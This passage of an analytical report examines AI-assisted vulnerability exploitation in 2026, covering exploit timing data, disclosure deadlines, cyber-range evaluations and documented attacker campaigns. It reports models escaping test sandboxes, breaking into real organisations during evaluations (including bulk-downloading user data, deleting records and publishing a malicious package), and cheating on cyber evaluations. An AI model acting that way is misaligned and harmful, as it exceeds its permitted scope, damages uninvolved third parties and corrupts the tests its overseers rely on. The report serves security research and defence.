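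*AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) uses the site's data to report a mean of minus eight hours on 23 July and a zero-day share above 80 per cent, and infers that four out of five exploits seen in attacks target unknown or undisclosed flaws. This doesn't follow, because the site records only the first attack on each flaw, and counts a flaw as a zero-day even if that attack came on the day of publication, when a patch may already have existed.

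### How fast attackers exploit patched flaws

For N-days, the useful measure is the time from the patch to the first attack, excluding flaws that attackers already had before the patch. Root Evidence (2026), a security start-up, measured this for flaws published since 2018 and found that 81 per cent of exploited flaws had a patch before the first confirmed attack. Zero Day Clock's yearly figures imply only about 63 per cent, although both rely mainly on the same two catalogues of exploited flaws. Part of the difference is probably that a patch can come out before the CVE entry or on the same day.

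Root Evidence puts the median delay from patch to first confirmed attack at 116 days for 2026, up to mid-July. Attackers exploited a third of that year's N-days within 30 days of the patch and 30 per cent after more than a year. Unrecorded earlier attacks would make the true delays shorter.

The security company VulnCheck groups the exploited flaws in its catalogue by when the evidence of exploitation appeared. This avoids the main bias in Zero Day Clock's recent years, because a flaw from 2019 that attackers first use in 2026 counts towards 2026. By this measure, attackers got faster. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 per cent, so zero-days do not explain the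 change.

The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggest where it came from:

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 (full year) | 2026 (first half) |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 256 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 | 75 |
| 32 days to a year | 228 | 156 |
| 1 to 4 years | 209 | 93 |
| More than 4 years | 111 | 55 |

Faster work from patches should show up first in the second row. Attackers exploited 75 flaws in that range in six months, nearly as many as in the whole of the year before. Garrity reads early exploitation as steady, at roughly 200 flaws per half-year, but he counts everything up to day 31, including attacks before publication. The rise in the second row rests on a small number of flaws in one half-year, and better reporting could also have produced it. Still, it is what one would expect if attackers had begun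 to exploit patches faster.

### Most flaws are never exploited

The speed at which AI builds exploits may not matter much, because attackers ignore nearly all flaws, and working code is already public for many of those they do exploit. Root Evidence found confirmed exploitation for 3,769 of the 253,912 flaws published since 2018, or 1.5 per cent. The share stayed below 2.2 per cent in every full year.

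Jeremiah Grossman, chief executive of Root Evidence, argues in *The Lion Isn’t Always In The Bushes* that people confuse what AI can do with what attackers are doing. In an April post, the company says attackers could exploit a wider range of flaws, but "they do not need to" because their current methods work. The company sells help identifying the few flaws that matter, so it benefits if customers believe this.

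VulnCheck's data are consistent with this. In the first half of 2026, 495 flaws had new evidence of exploitation, equal to 1.4 per cent of the CVEs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Flaws that researchers had found with AI were no more attractive to attackers than other flaws, and 14 of the 1,061 were exploited. Garrity calls the impact of AI so far "real but modest".

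The falling share is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because defenders have to worry about how many flaws attackers use. That number rose by 10 per cent on the previous half-year, and the share fell only because the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent. The number of exploited flaws among those published in 2026 may also keep rising, since many attacks come years after publication.

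Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports much faster growth. It says the number of newly disclosed, high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, and the mean time to exploitation fell from 61 to 28.5 days. But Rapid7 counts only seven such flaws for 2022, while Zero Day Clock lists 450 exploited flaws of all severities for that year. Rapid7's low count suggests that much of the growth comes from it tracking more flaws.

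The other half of the objection, that exploits are often public already, is correct. But AI adds most to the exposure in the days before anyone publishes an exploit, and for flaws that never get a public exploit.

### Would cheap exploits change which flaws are worth attacking?

The low share may partly reflect what exploits used to cost. Suppose an obscure product has 200 unpatched systems on the internet, and an attacker could make $50 from each after other expenses, or $10,000 in total. The attacker would lose money paying a specialist $20,000 to build the exploit, but would profit if it cost about $2,000, roughly the cost per Windows exploit in Anthropic's study. If many of the flaws that attackers ignore are like this one, past exploitation rates are a poor guide to future ones.

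Caleb Sima of the security company WhiteRabbit expects AI to greatly increase the share of flaws that attackers weaponise. In Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, he puts that share at less than 5 per cent and imagines it rising to 60. He offers no evidence for the 60, which seems far too high. Many flaws give an attacker nothing useful, however much effort goes into exploiting them, and others are in software that almost nobody runs.

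The argument is also stronger for neglected flaws than for small victims. An attacker pays for an exploit once and can use it on every vulnerable system, so cheaper exploits make less widely used software worth attacking. Whether a small company is worth attacking depends more on the cost of each break-in, including moving through the network and collecting a ransom. A cheaper exploit doesn't lower those costs, though AI might lower them in other ways.

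Some data suggest that attackers will use minor flaws when doing so takes little effort. A third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. Such sites often belong to small organisations. But Garrity links much of the longer-term growth in this category to companies that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress flaws on a large scale, and nothing in the data ties the attacks to AI.

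Old flaws are a better test. If easier exploit development were leading attackers back to neglected flaws, those more than a year old should make up a growing share of the flaws exploited. In VulnCheck's counts, their share fell from 36 per cent in 2025 to 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Attackers do return to old flaws, including 55 that had been public for more than four years, but by June there was no sign that they were doing so more than before.

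The test is limited because the strongest exploit-building model in those months was not on public sale, and because researchers are most likely to miss attacks on rare software or small firms. VulnCheck detected attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws using vulnerable machines that it runs itself, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. For now, a sound economic argument supports the claim that AI will widen the range of exploited flaws, but there is very little direct evidence for it.

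### Should researchers disclose flaws sooner?

Faster exploits have also revived an old dispute about how long researchers should keep a flaw secret. The custom is to tell the software's maker and give it up to 90 days to release a fix before publishing. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains why Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, thinks AI has made that period indefensible.

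His best-known example is React, a widely used framework for building websites. After its developers released several security fixes, Anand used the changed code to produce a working exploit within 30 minutes, with a language model doing most of the work. Anand says that the exploit caused only a denial of service, meaning that it stopped the application from working, and that he ran it against a test application on his own machine. He believes that an attacker could have gained more from the flaw with further effort. That may be true, but going from causing a crash to gaining control has been the hardest step for most models.

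The React case shows how little time users have once a patch is public, but the 90 days run before that, so a shorter deadline would not have given React's users any more time to install the fix.

In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store get anything for free. He was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. If ten other honest researchers can find the same flaw that quickly, some dishonest ones probably have too, and keeping it secret then protects only the attackers. He wants makers to fix critical flaws at once and researchers to press for the shortest deadline they can get.

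This argument is more convincing the more often attackers find a flaw independently before its deadline. If they usually do, early publication warns the victims, but otherwise it gives attackers a flaw they did not have. Eleven reports of one flaw is striking, but the store could repair its own website without waiting for customers to install anything. When software runs on other people's machines, publication also starts the slow process of patching them, and a hurried fix is more likely to be faulty.

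Makers might also be unable to keep up with a shorter deadline. Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft of the security company Hexaplex say on Zero Day Clock's site that they reported 15 critical flaws in operating system kernels to eight vendors, and that only one was patched. Garrity found that more than 150 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had passed their disclosure deadline without the company publishing details. He doesn't say why, but if the fixes were not ready, a shorter deadline would only have increased the number overdue.

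Anand's last example, a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, supports both sides of the argument. Its finder had agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Even that was too long, because others who had found the same kind of flaw published within hours. But no distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

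## What can models do against weakly defended networks, and where do defences stop them?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for testing. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts against a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network. Models have done much worse in the few tests that included a capable defender, but they have made more progress against the protections built into software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September, broke out of a hardened browser.

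### What an attacker still has to do after the exploit

An exploit usually gives an attacker only a foothold, such as control of one machine. The Citrix Bleed intruders, for example, still had to collect login details and move to other systems. Most of these later steps depend on earlier ones, and a clumsy step may alert the victim.

Some models write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own errors, according to *CyScenarioBench* from Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to attack computer systems.

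A cyber range tests the whole sequence of steps in an attack. It is a simulated network with its own machines, accounts and weaknesses, which a model can attack without harming anyone. Researchers give the model a goal and a way into the network, then measure how far it gets.

### The Last Ones

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate parts of a network), and the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI design and build its ranges, according to the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

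The attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones and lists the skills involved, including exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The model works as a simple agent with Kali Linux, a standard collection of security-testing tools. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

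AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in the April test. Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 and never finished. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The same post reports that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, although some accounts say 2.

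Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and the rise from three to six could easily be chance. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. The April version could not complete it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts, becoming the first model to do so.

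AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while Mythos Preview was still making progress. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven earlier models, with each tenfold increase in tokens producing roughly the same amount of extra progress. An attacker who spent more than AISI could therefore expect to get somewhat further.

Open-weight models do less well. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. Safeguards hardly hindered either open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's shorter tasks but did them when the testers asked again.

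### What a break-in might cost

A run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices matter for small companies. A cheaper exploit alone does little to reduce the cost of each break-in, but a model that also does the rest of the work could reduce it.

None of those four models finished the range, so $85 did not buy a takeover. If a model that finishes in 3 of 10 attempts cost ten times as much to run, each takeover would cost about $2,800, which may not be much less than 20 hours of a skilled attacker's time. The attacker would gain more from not needing to find a skilled person and being able to attack many companies at once.

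Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that this scarcity of skill has protected small firms until now. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, even if its defences are poor, because experts have more valuable targets. If models make expert work cheap, such companies become worth attacking. Irregular also expects the extra attacks to produce more alerts than human analysts can check. This is an argument, not a measurement, but the range results make it more plausible than when models got stuck after a few steps.

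### What the range leaves out

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has network access, which seems fair. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

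The range is also easier than a real network because its builders made sure there was a route to the data. In a real company, the only machine worth reaching may have no weakness the model can use. The range also starts after the first break-in, while Anthropic's N-day study tested whether models could build exploits but included no network to use them in. Neither test therefore covers a whole attack, from a new patch to stolen data.

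A model may also complete a step in a way that would not work outside the test. AISI reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a good reason to check how a model completed a cyber range before counting the run as a successful attack.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target. A company that installs a patch but leaves an earlier intruder's changes in place could therefore be easier to attack the second time.

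### Adding a defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested an attacking AI agent with and without a second agent defending the network. Without the defender, the attacker took over all 16 machines in a military intelligence scenario and 11 of 13 in an enterprise one. The researchers then repeated the attacks with a defender that could tighten settings, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

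With Opus 4.6 as the defender, the attacker took over none of the 16 machines in the military scenario. In the enterprise scenario, the attacker worked three times more slowly and took over 45 per cent fewer machines, about six instead of 11. On a separate open-source range, the best defence reduced the attacker's success rate from 100 per cent to zero on networks of six and 30 machines.

Those zeros on the open-source range are weaker evidence than they look, because each session lasted only an hour and a slower attacker may have run out of time. The researchers also counted only flags (hidden pieces of data) and captured machines, so defenders were not penalised for locking out ordinary users. A company could not let an agent change the settings of every computer within minutes while its staff were working. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER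 RANGES, which supplied the two larger scenarios, and both companies benefit if AI defenders look useful.

Detecting an intruder quickly is of little use if the defender then fails to change the network's login details. The researchers also tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender in the enterprise scenario. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the attacker still took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. The smaller model had not replaced the login details, and it had locked itself out of the network.

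*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that successfully defended two cyber ranges, which combine office and industrial systems, against seven attack chains based on real techniques. The system uses fast, fixed responses for known threats, because logs arrive faster than current models can read them and a model free to take any action could disrupt the network it is protecting. It uses language models for attacks that require more interpretation, such as stolen logins or several intruders at once. An AI attacker that changes its plan when blocked might be harder to stop.

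AISI said in April that it would build ranges with software that detects attacks on individual machines, monitoring, and people or programs that respond in real time. Its ranges still lacked these in July, and its list of posts as of 25 November had no titles about results from a defended range. There is therefore much less evidence about defended networks than about undefended ones.

### Hardened software

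Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found "clear limitations against hardened targets". Irregular tested the model without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI adds for release. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. OpenAI similarly concluded in its own safety report on GPT-5.6 that Sol could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

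One of Sol's successes shows how a model can use a fix to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Irregular asked Sol to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. Sol searched the history of the sandbox's source code and found a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the installed version still had the flaw, and it had a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared. The fix reached users four days later. Unlike the models in Anthropic's Firefox study, Sol had to pick the security fix out of the other changes by itself.

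GPT-6 Astra is much stronger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with Sol on the same, slightly larger set of challenges, of which Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol 34. The table gives the success rates, together with those on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios and its shorter tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
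| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are predictions and not very accurate, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. So the zero on the elite challenges does not show exactly where Astra's limit lies. But Irregular also states that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

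OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system when experts directed it at them. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. These results helped OpenAI decide that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

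The two accounts may both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Irregular and OpenAI probably used different targets. In Irregular's browser challenge, Astra took control of the part that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox and notes that a full attack would also have to escape it. OpenAI's experts got the model to produce such an escape. OpenAI does not say how much those experts contributed, and it has not named the browser or the operating system, so outsiders can't check how well protected they were.

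Astra's improvement weakens the built-in protections that late patchers rely on, such as V8's heap sandbox, which stopped most public models in ExploitBench. OpenAI also tested Astra and Sol on 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol while using far fewer tokens. These protections are now likely to delay the strongest models but not reliably stop them.

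### Avoiding detection

Avoiding detection is the only area in Irregular's table where Astra barely improved. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It never failed at the other two kinds of task, so both unsolved tasks must have been about avoiding detection. Irregular had also listed operational security, the care an attacker takes not to be noticed, among Sol's weaknesses.

An intrusion requires many steps. If five steps each carried a risk of detection, and a model avoided detection 52 per cent of the time at each one independently, it would get through all five unnoticed in only about 4 per cent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 companies at once would still expect to get through unnoticed at about four. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in risk and are not independent.

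The calculation also assumes that someone is monitoring the network. Monitoring doesn't help an organisation if nobody reads the alerts at night or if the response takes longer than the attack.

### Real organisations

In 2026, models also broke into real organisations during tests that should have stayed within simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model during tests built by Irregular. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on public models, but kept their safety training.

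The victims' weaknesses were mostly basic. Anthropic mentions weak passwords, services that required no login, and a debugging page that displayed login details to anyone who found it. The research model also used SQL injection, which means inserting database commands into an input that a program fails to check. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of software for the Python programming language, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One system belonged to a security company whose scanner apparently treated such packages as safe to install.

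Anthropic names no patched flaw in any of the three cases and says the models did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. The models were able to exploit harder flaws but did not need to. Anthropic doesn't list every weakness that Opus 4.7 used, so a missing patch could have played some part there. But installing every update would not have fixed a weak password or an open debugging page.

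Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The same account describes a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed the intrusion, so the lack of defenders in AISI's range is more realistic than it seems, at least for some companies. PyPI's automatic security systems did remove the malicious package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it.

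In a similar incident, agents acted against real people and organisations while AISI was comparing two ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 such actions and that AISI knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 to Sol, whose cyber classifiers AISI had switched off to measure what the model could do.

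OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had also reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models used a zero-day to leave the test environment, but that is not evidence of how well Hugging Face patched its own systems.

These cases show that models can break into poorly protected organisations, but not how often they would succeed against a particular one. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. That would be a poor result for an attacker who wanted a specific victim, but one break-in might be enough for a criminal willing to extort any company.

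## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers used AI in many break-ins in 2026, but mostly to get in through weak passwords, stolen login details and phishing. Several reports also describe AI agents that attacked through known flaws, but in the best documented case the flaw had been public for more than a year. There is still little evidence that an attacker's model has turned a new patch into an exploit, as Mythos Preview did in the laboratory.

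### Six hundred firewalls and no exploit

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon Web Services' investigation, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), reports that the attacker scanned for the firewalls' management pages and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left these pages, where administrators change the settings, open to the whole internet, and the devices required no second login step.

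Each firewall's configuration file then gave the attacker more passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used scripts written with AI to decrypt and sort these files. At several organisations, the attacker then took over Active Directory, the Windows system that manages user accounts, and copied all its login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers, and AWS thinks this may have been preparation for ransomware.

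AWS thinks this was one person or a small group with low to medium skill. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write the tools and plan the attacks. Once, the attacker gave a model a victim's complete network layout and working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining systems.

The attacker tried known flaws, including one from 2019 and one from 2024, but mostly failed. Some services already had the patch, some ports were closed, and some flaws did not apply to the victim's software version. The attacker could not compile a custom exploit or work out why one had failed. The notes on one victim describe its main systems as "well-protected". When a target was hardened, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

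The campaign is strong evidence that ordinary commercial models can help an unskilled attacker break into many unhardened networks. It is less clear how many of the 600 devices the attacker could have compromised without AI, because guessing passwords on exposed devices already took little skill. The models probably helped more with the work inside the networks.

We can learn much less about N-days from the campaign. A better model would not have got the attacker into services that were already patched. It might have helped where a flaw was still unpatched and the attacker couldn't get an exploit to work, but AWS doesn't say how often that happened. The campaign also ended before Anthropic and AISI tested Mythos Preview, and AWS doesn't name the models the attacker used.

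### What Anthropic has seen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose notable operations, so they are not typical. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

Anthropic's report mentions known flaws mostly in general terms. It lists "racing N-day patches for mass exploitation" among the methods of opportunistic criminals, and unpatched edge devices among the familiar ways to break in. But most of the break-ins it describes in detail began differently. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, usually started with stolen login details. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys that developers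 had left in the code. A Russian espionage group relied mainly on phishing.

Some attackers used AI to exploit flaws that nobody had patched. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through an undocumented WordPress flaw, using an exploit that Claude helped develop and debug. Cognyte's *A First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Detected in the Wild* summarises a similar case, in which Google researchers say criminals used AI to generate an exploit for an unknown flaw in a web administration tool. The attack was stopped before the criminals could use the exploit on a large scale.

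The case closest to N-day exploitation involves a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, two of whose members were undergraduates. The group had Claude reverse-engineer network appliance firmware, suggest possible flaws, write exploits and test them on laboratory copies until one worked. One such effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also compared internet-facing systems with lists of known vulnerabilities. It had working exploits for several families of appliances and tried to exploit those appliances at government organisations, but Anthropic does not say how many attempts succeeded.

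A group that can do this could probably also exploit N-days, since a patch would let it skip most of the search for a flaw. Anthropic doesn't report that the group exploited any.

Anthropic argues that commentators pay too much attention to exploits, and that AI adds more risk by speeding up the whole attack. Its cases fit this view. In one, an intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

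A broader Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network.

Guru and colleagues scored 33 per cent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 per cent in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned. They sorted the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques that does not separate N-days from zero-days, so the published figures cannot show how many attackers worked from patches.

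A developer detects only some of the misuse of AI models. Anthropic cannot observe attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines or use another company's service. Even on Anthropic's own service, an attacker with a stolen customer key can look like the customer, as the French-speaking activist did for a month.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, gathers evidence without depending on developers, by collecting the prompt logs that attackers leave on computers where they used AI tools. These logs overrepresent careless attackers, as does much of the other evidence. For example, AWS could describe the FortiGate campaign in such detail because the attacker had stored plans, source code and victims' data on a server that anyone could access.

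### AI agents and known flaws

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on a known flaw is a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) presents it as the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. It began at a server running Langflow, a free program for building AI applications. The server had a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that lets anyone run code on it without logging in and that CISA had listed as exploited since May 2025.

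From there the attacker turned to a second server, which held a company's database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The attacker tried several methods on Nacos at once, including a login bypass from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. The agent then encrypted 1,342 settings and left a ransom note. The agent had displayed the encryption key once without saving or sending it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data.

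Clark infers the use of AI from the attacker's behaviour. The code contained long comments explaining the choice of targets, which people rarely write in commands they will use only once. After a login failed, the attacker took 31 seconds to produce a corrected program that dealt with the specific cause. This is convincing evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that no human was directing the model, because Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions.

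This attack is a poor example of harm from an unpatched flaw, for two reasons. First, the attacker logged in to the second server's database with an administrator's password of unknown origin, and could perhaps have done the same damage without exploiting any flaw. Second, the Langflow server may have been a decoy. Clark mentions text "planted" for the attacker to read and a file captured inside a "jail", which is a closed-off environment. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) also reports that the attacker later returned to the same server through the same flaw. A real owner would probably have patched it by then.

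The return visit does show how well the agent could adapt. After failing to download its new ransomware, it took less than five and a half minutes to write and correct a series of scripts and find another way to run the program on the host machine. Building the exploit for Langflow would have been much easier, since attackers had been exploiting that flaw for over a year.

Other reports describe agents that chose or adapted exploits during an attack:

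- Unit 42 found an attacker whose agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. When its first exploit failed because of the target's restrictive settings, the agent searched by itself for known critical flaws, starting with ten families of products.
- Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* quotes the security company Hunt.io, which found that the two AI tools "reworked exploits after failed attempts". Hunt.io later described a second campaign, with different targets, in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026).
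- iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports more than 900 successful exploits by an operation that had built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into its work.
- CloudSEK, another security company, recovered an attacker's files, which included transcripts from AI agents and a toolkit for exploiting WordPress sites in large numbers.

After a failure, the DeepSeek agent looked for another way in, which the FortiGate attacker could not do alone. But these cases don't establish that a model wrote the original exploits. The closest match to the laboratory results is probably an operator, described by Ezra and Zhang, who used an open-weight model to break in through two flaws disclosed four days earlier.

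### Fast attacks on PHP and WordPress

An attack that quickly follows a disclosure does not by itself show that the attackers used AI, though news reports often credit AI in such cases. The PHP flaws of October 2026, known as PHP2Shell, are an example.

Researchers at Calif and Wiz found the two flaws in August, and details leaked on 20 October, a day before the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

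The specific AI use described in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* is by the researchers who discovered the flaws, not by the hackers in its headline. The article also gives other reasons for the speed. Calif had accidentally published a video of a working exploit, and purported exploit code was on GitHub before the patch. The attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October came before all of this, and Amazon does not know how that attacker learned of the flaws.

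Almost all the recorded attempts failed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts by 28 October and two confirmed successes, both by one attacker against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security says that most public exploits did not work reliably on real systems. Many were "vibe coded", meaning that people had let AI write them. The exploits also had to get past a standard protection that places a program's code at random positions in memory. For these flaws, AI may have increased attempts more than break-ins.

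One group did take control of 25 firewall and management servers made by Palo Alto Networks, some of them in a network linked to the US government, on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after PHP's patch. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that the group combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (2026) adds that the group scanned about 19,000 firewalls, selected 240 and broke into 24 of them, along with one management server.

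The first successful attack that GreyNoise confirmed came four days after these attacks. Decoy machines like GreyNoise's can miss an attacker who picks targets carefully.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Dream's account of how the group decrypted the firewall's software, prepared the exploit for nine versions and tested it in a laboratory. Models can do some of this work. On the attackers' system, Dream found Claude Code, about 40 scripts that looked partly machine-written, and an AI-based attack tool set up to use two Chinese models.

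The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an "AI-assisted" chain of exploits, which goes further than the evidence. Dream cautioned that it had no direct evidence that AI had created the exploits or carried out the attacks, according to Tom's Guide. The campaign shows that attackers can exploit a hard flaw within days of a patch, but a skilled team might have done this without AI, especially if it had learned of the flaws before the patch.

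Attackers can also benefit from AI that they never use themselves. In July 2026 a researcher at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two WordPress flaws that together let an outsider take over a site. Securonix, a security company, says this took about ten hours of model time and $25. WordPress released the patch on 17 July. According to Searchlight Cyber (2026), public proof-of-concept exploits appeared within hours and attacks began in less than two days. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that attackers left hidden access tools on vulnerable servers.

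Securonix says people had used AI to compare the old and new code and then published the resulting exploits. If so, AI shortened the time to the first attacks, even though the attackers may only have copied those exploits. An investigator who searched the attackers' machines for AI tools would miss this effect.

### Why have attackers not done more?

Judged by the number of victims, attackers' campaigns have probably already matched the scale of the incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Moody's said in its report of 19 October that no campaign on that scale had been publicly documented, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But Anthropic's models broke into three organisations in the incidents it disclosed in July, while the FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 devices. In September, Anthropic also described how criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging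 to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The statement is easier to defend if it means agents that find and exploit difficult flaws without being told to, as OpenAI's models did when they used a zero-day to leave their test environment. None of the attackers' campaigns clearly matches that. Dream's findings, published a week after Moody's report, don't settle the matter because AI's role in that campaign is unproven.

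Attackers probably haven't done more with AI mainly because they have limited access to the best models. Publicly available models built few complete exploits in laboratory tests, so we would expect attackers who depend on them to achieve roughly what they have so far. Some have tried to get access to better models. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

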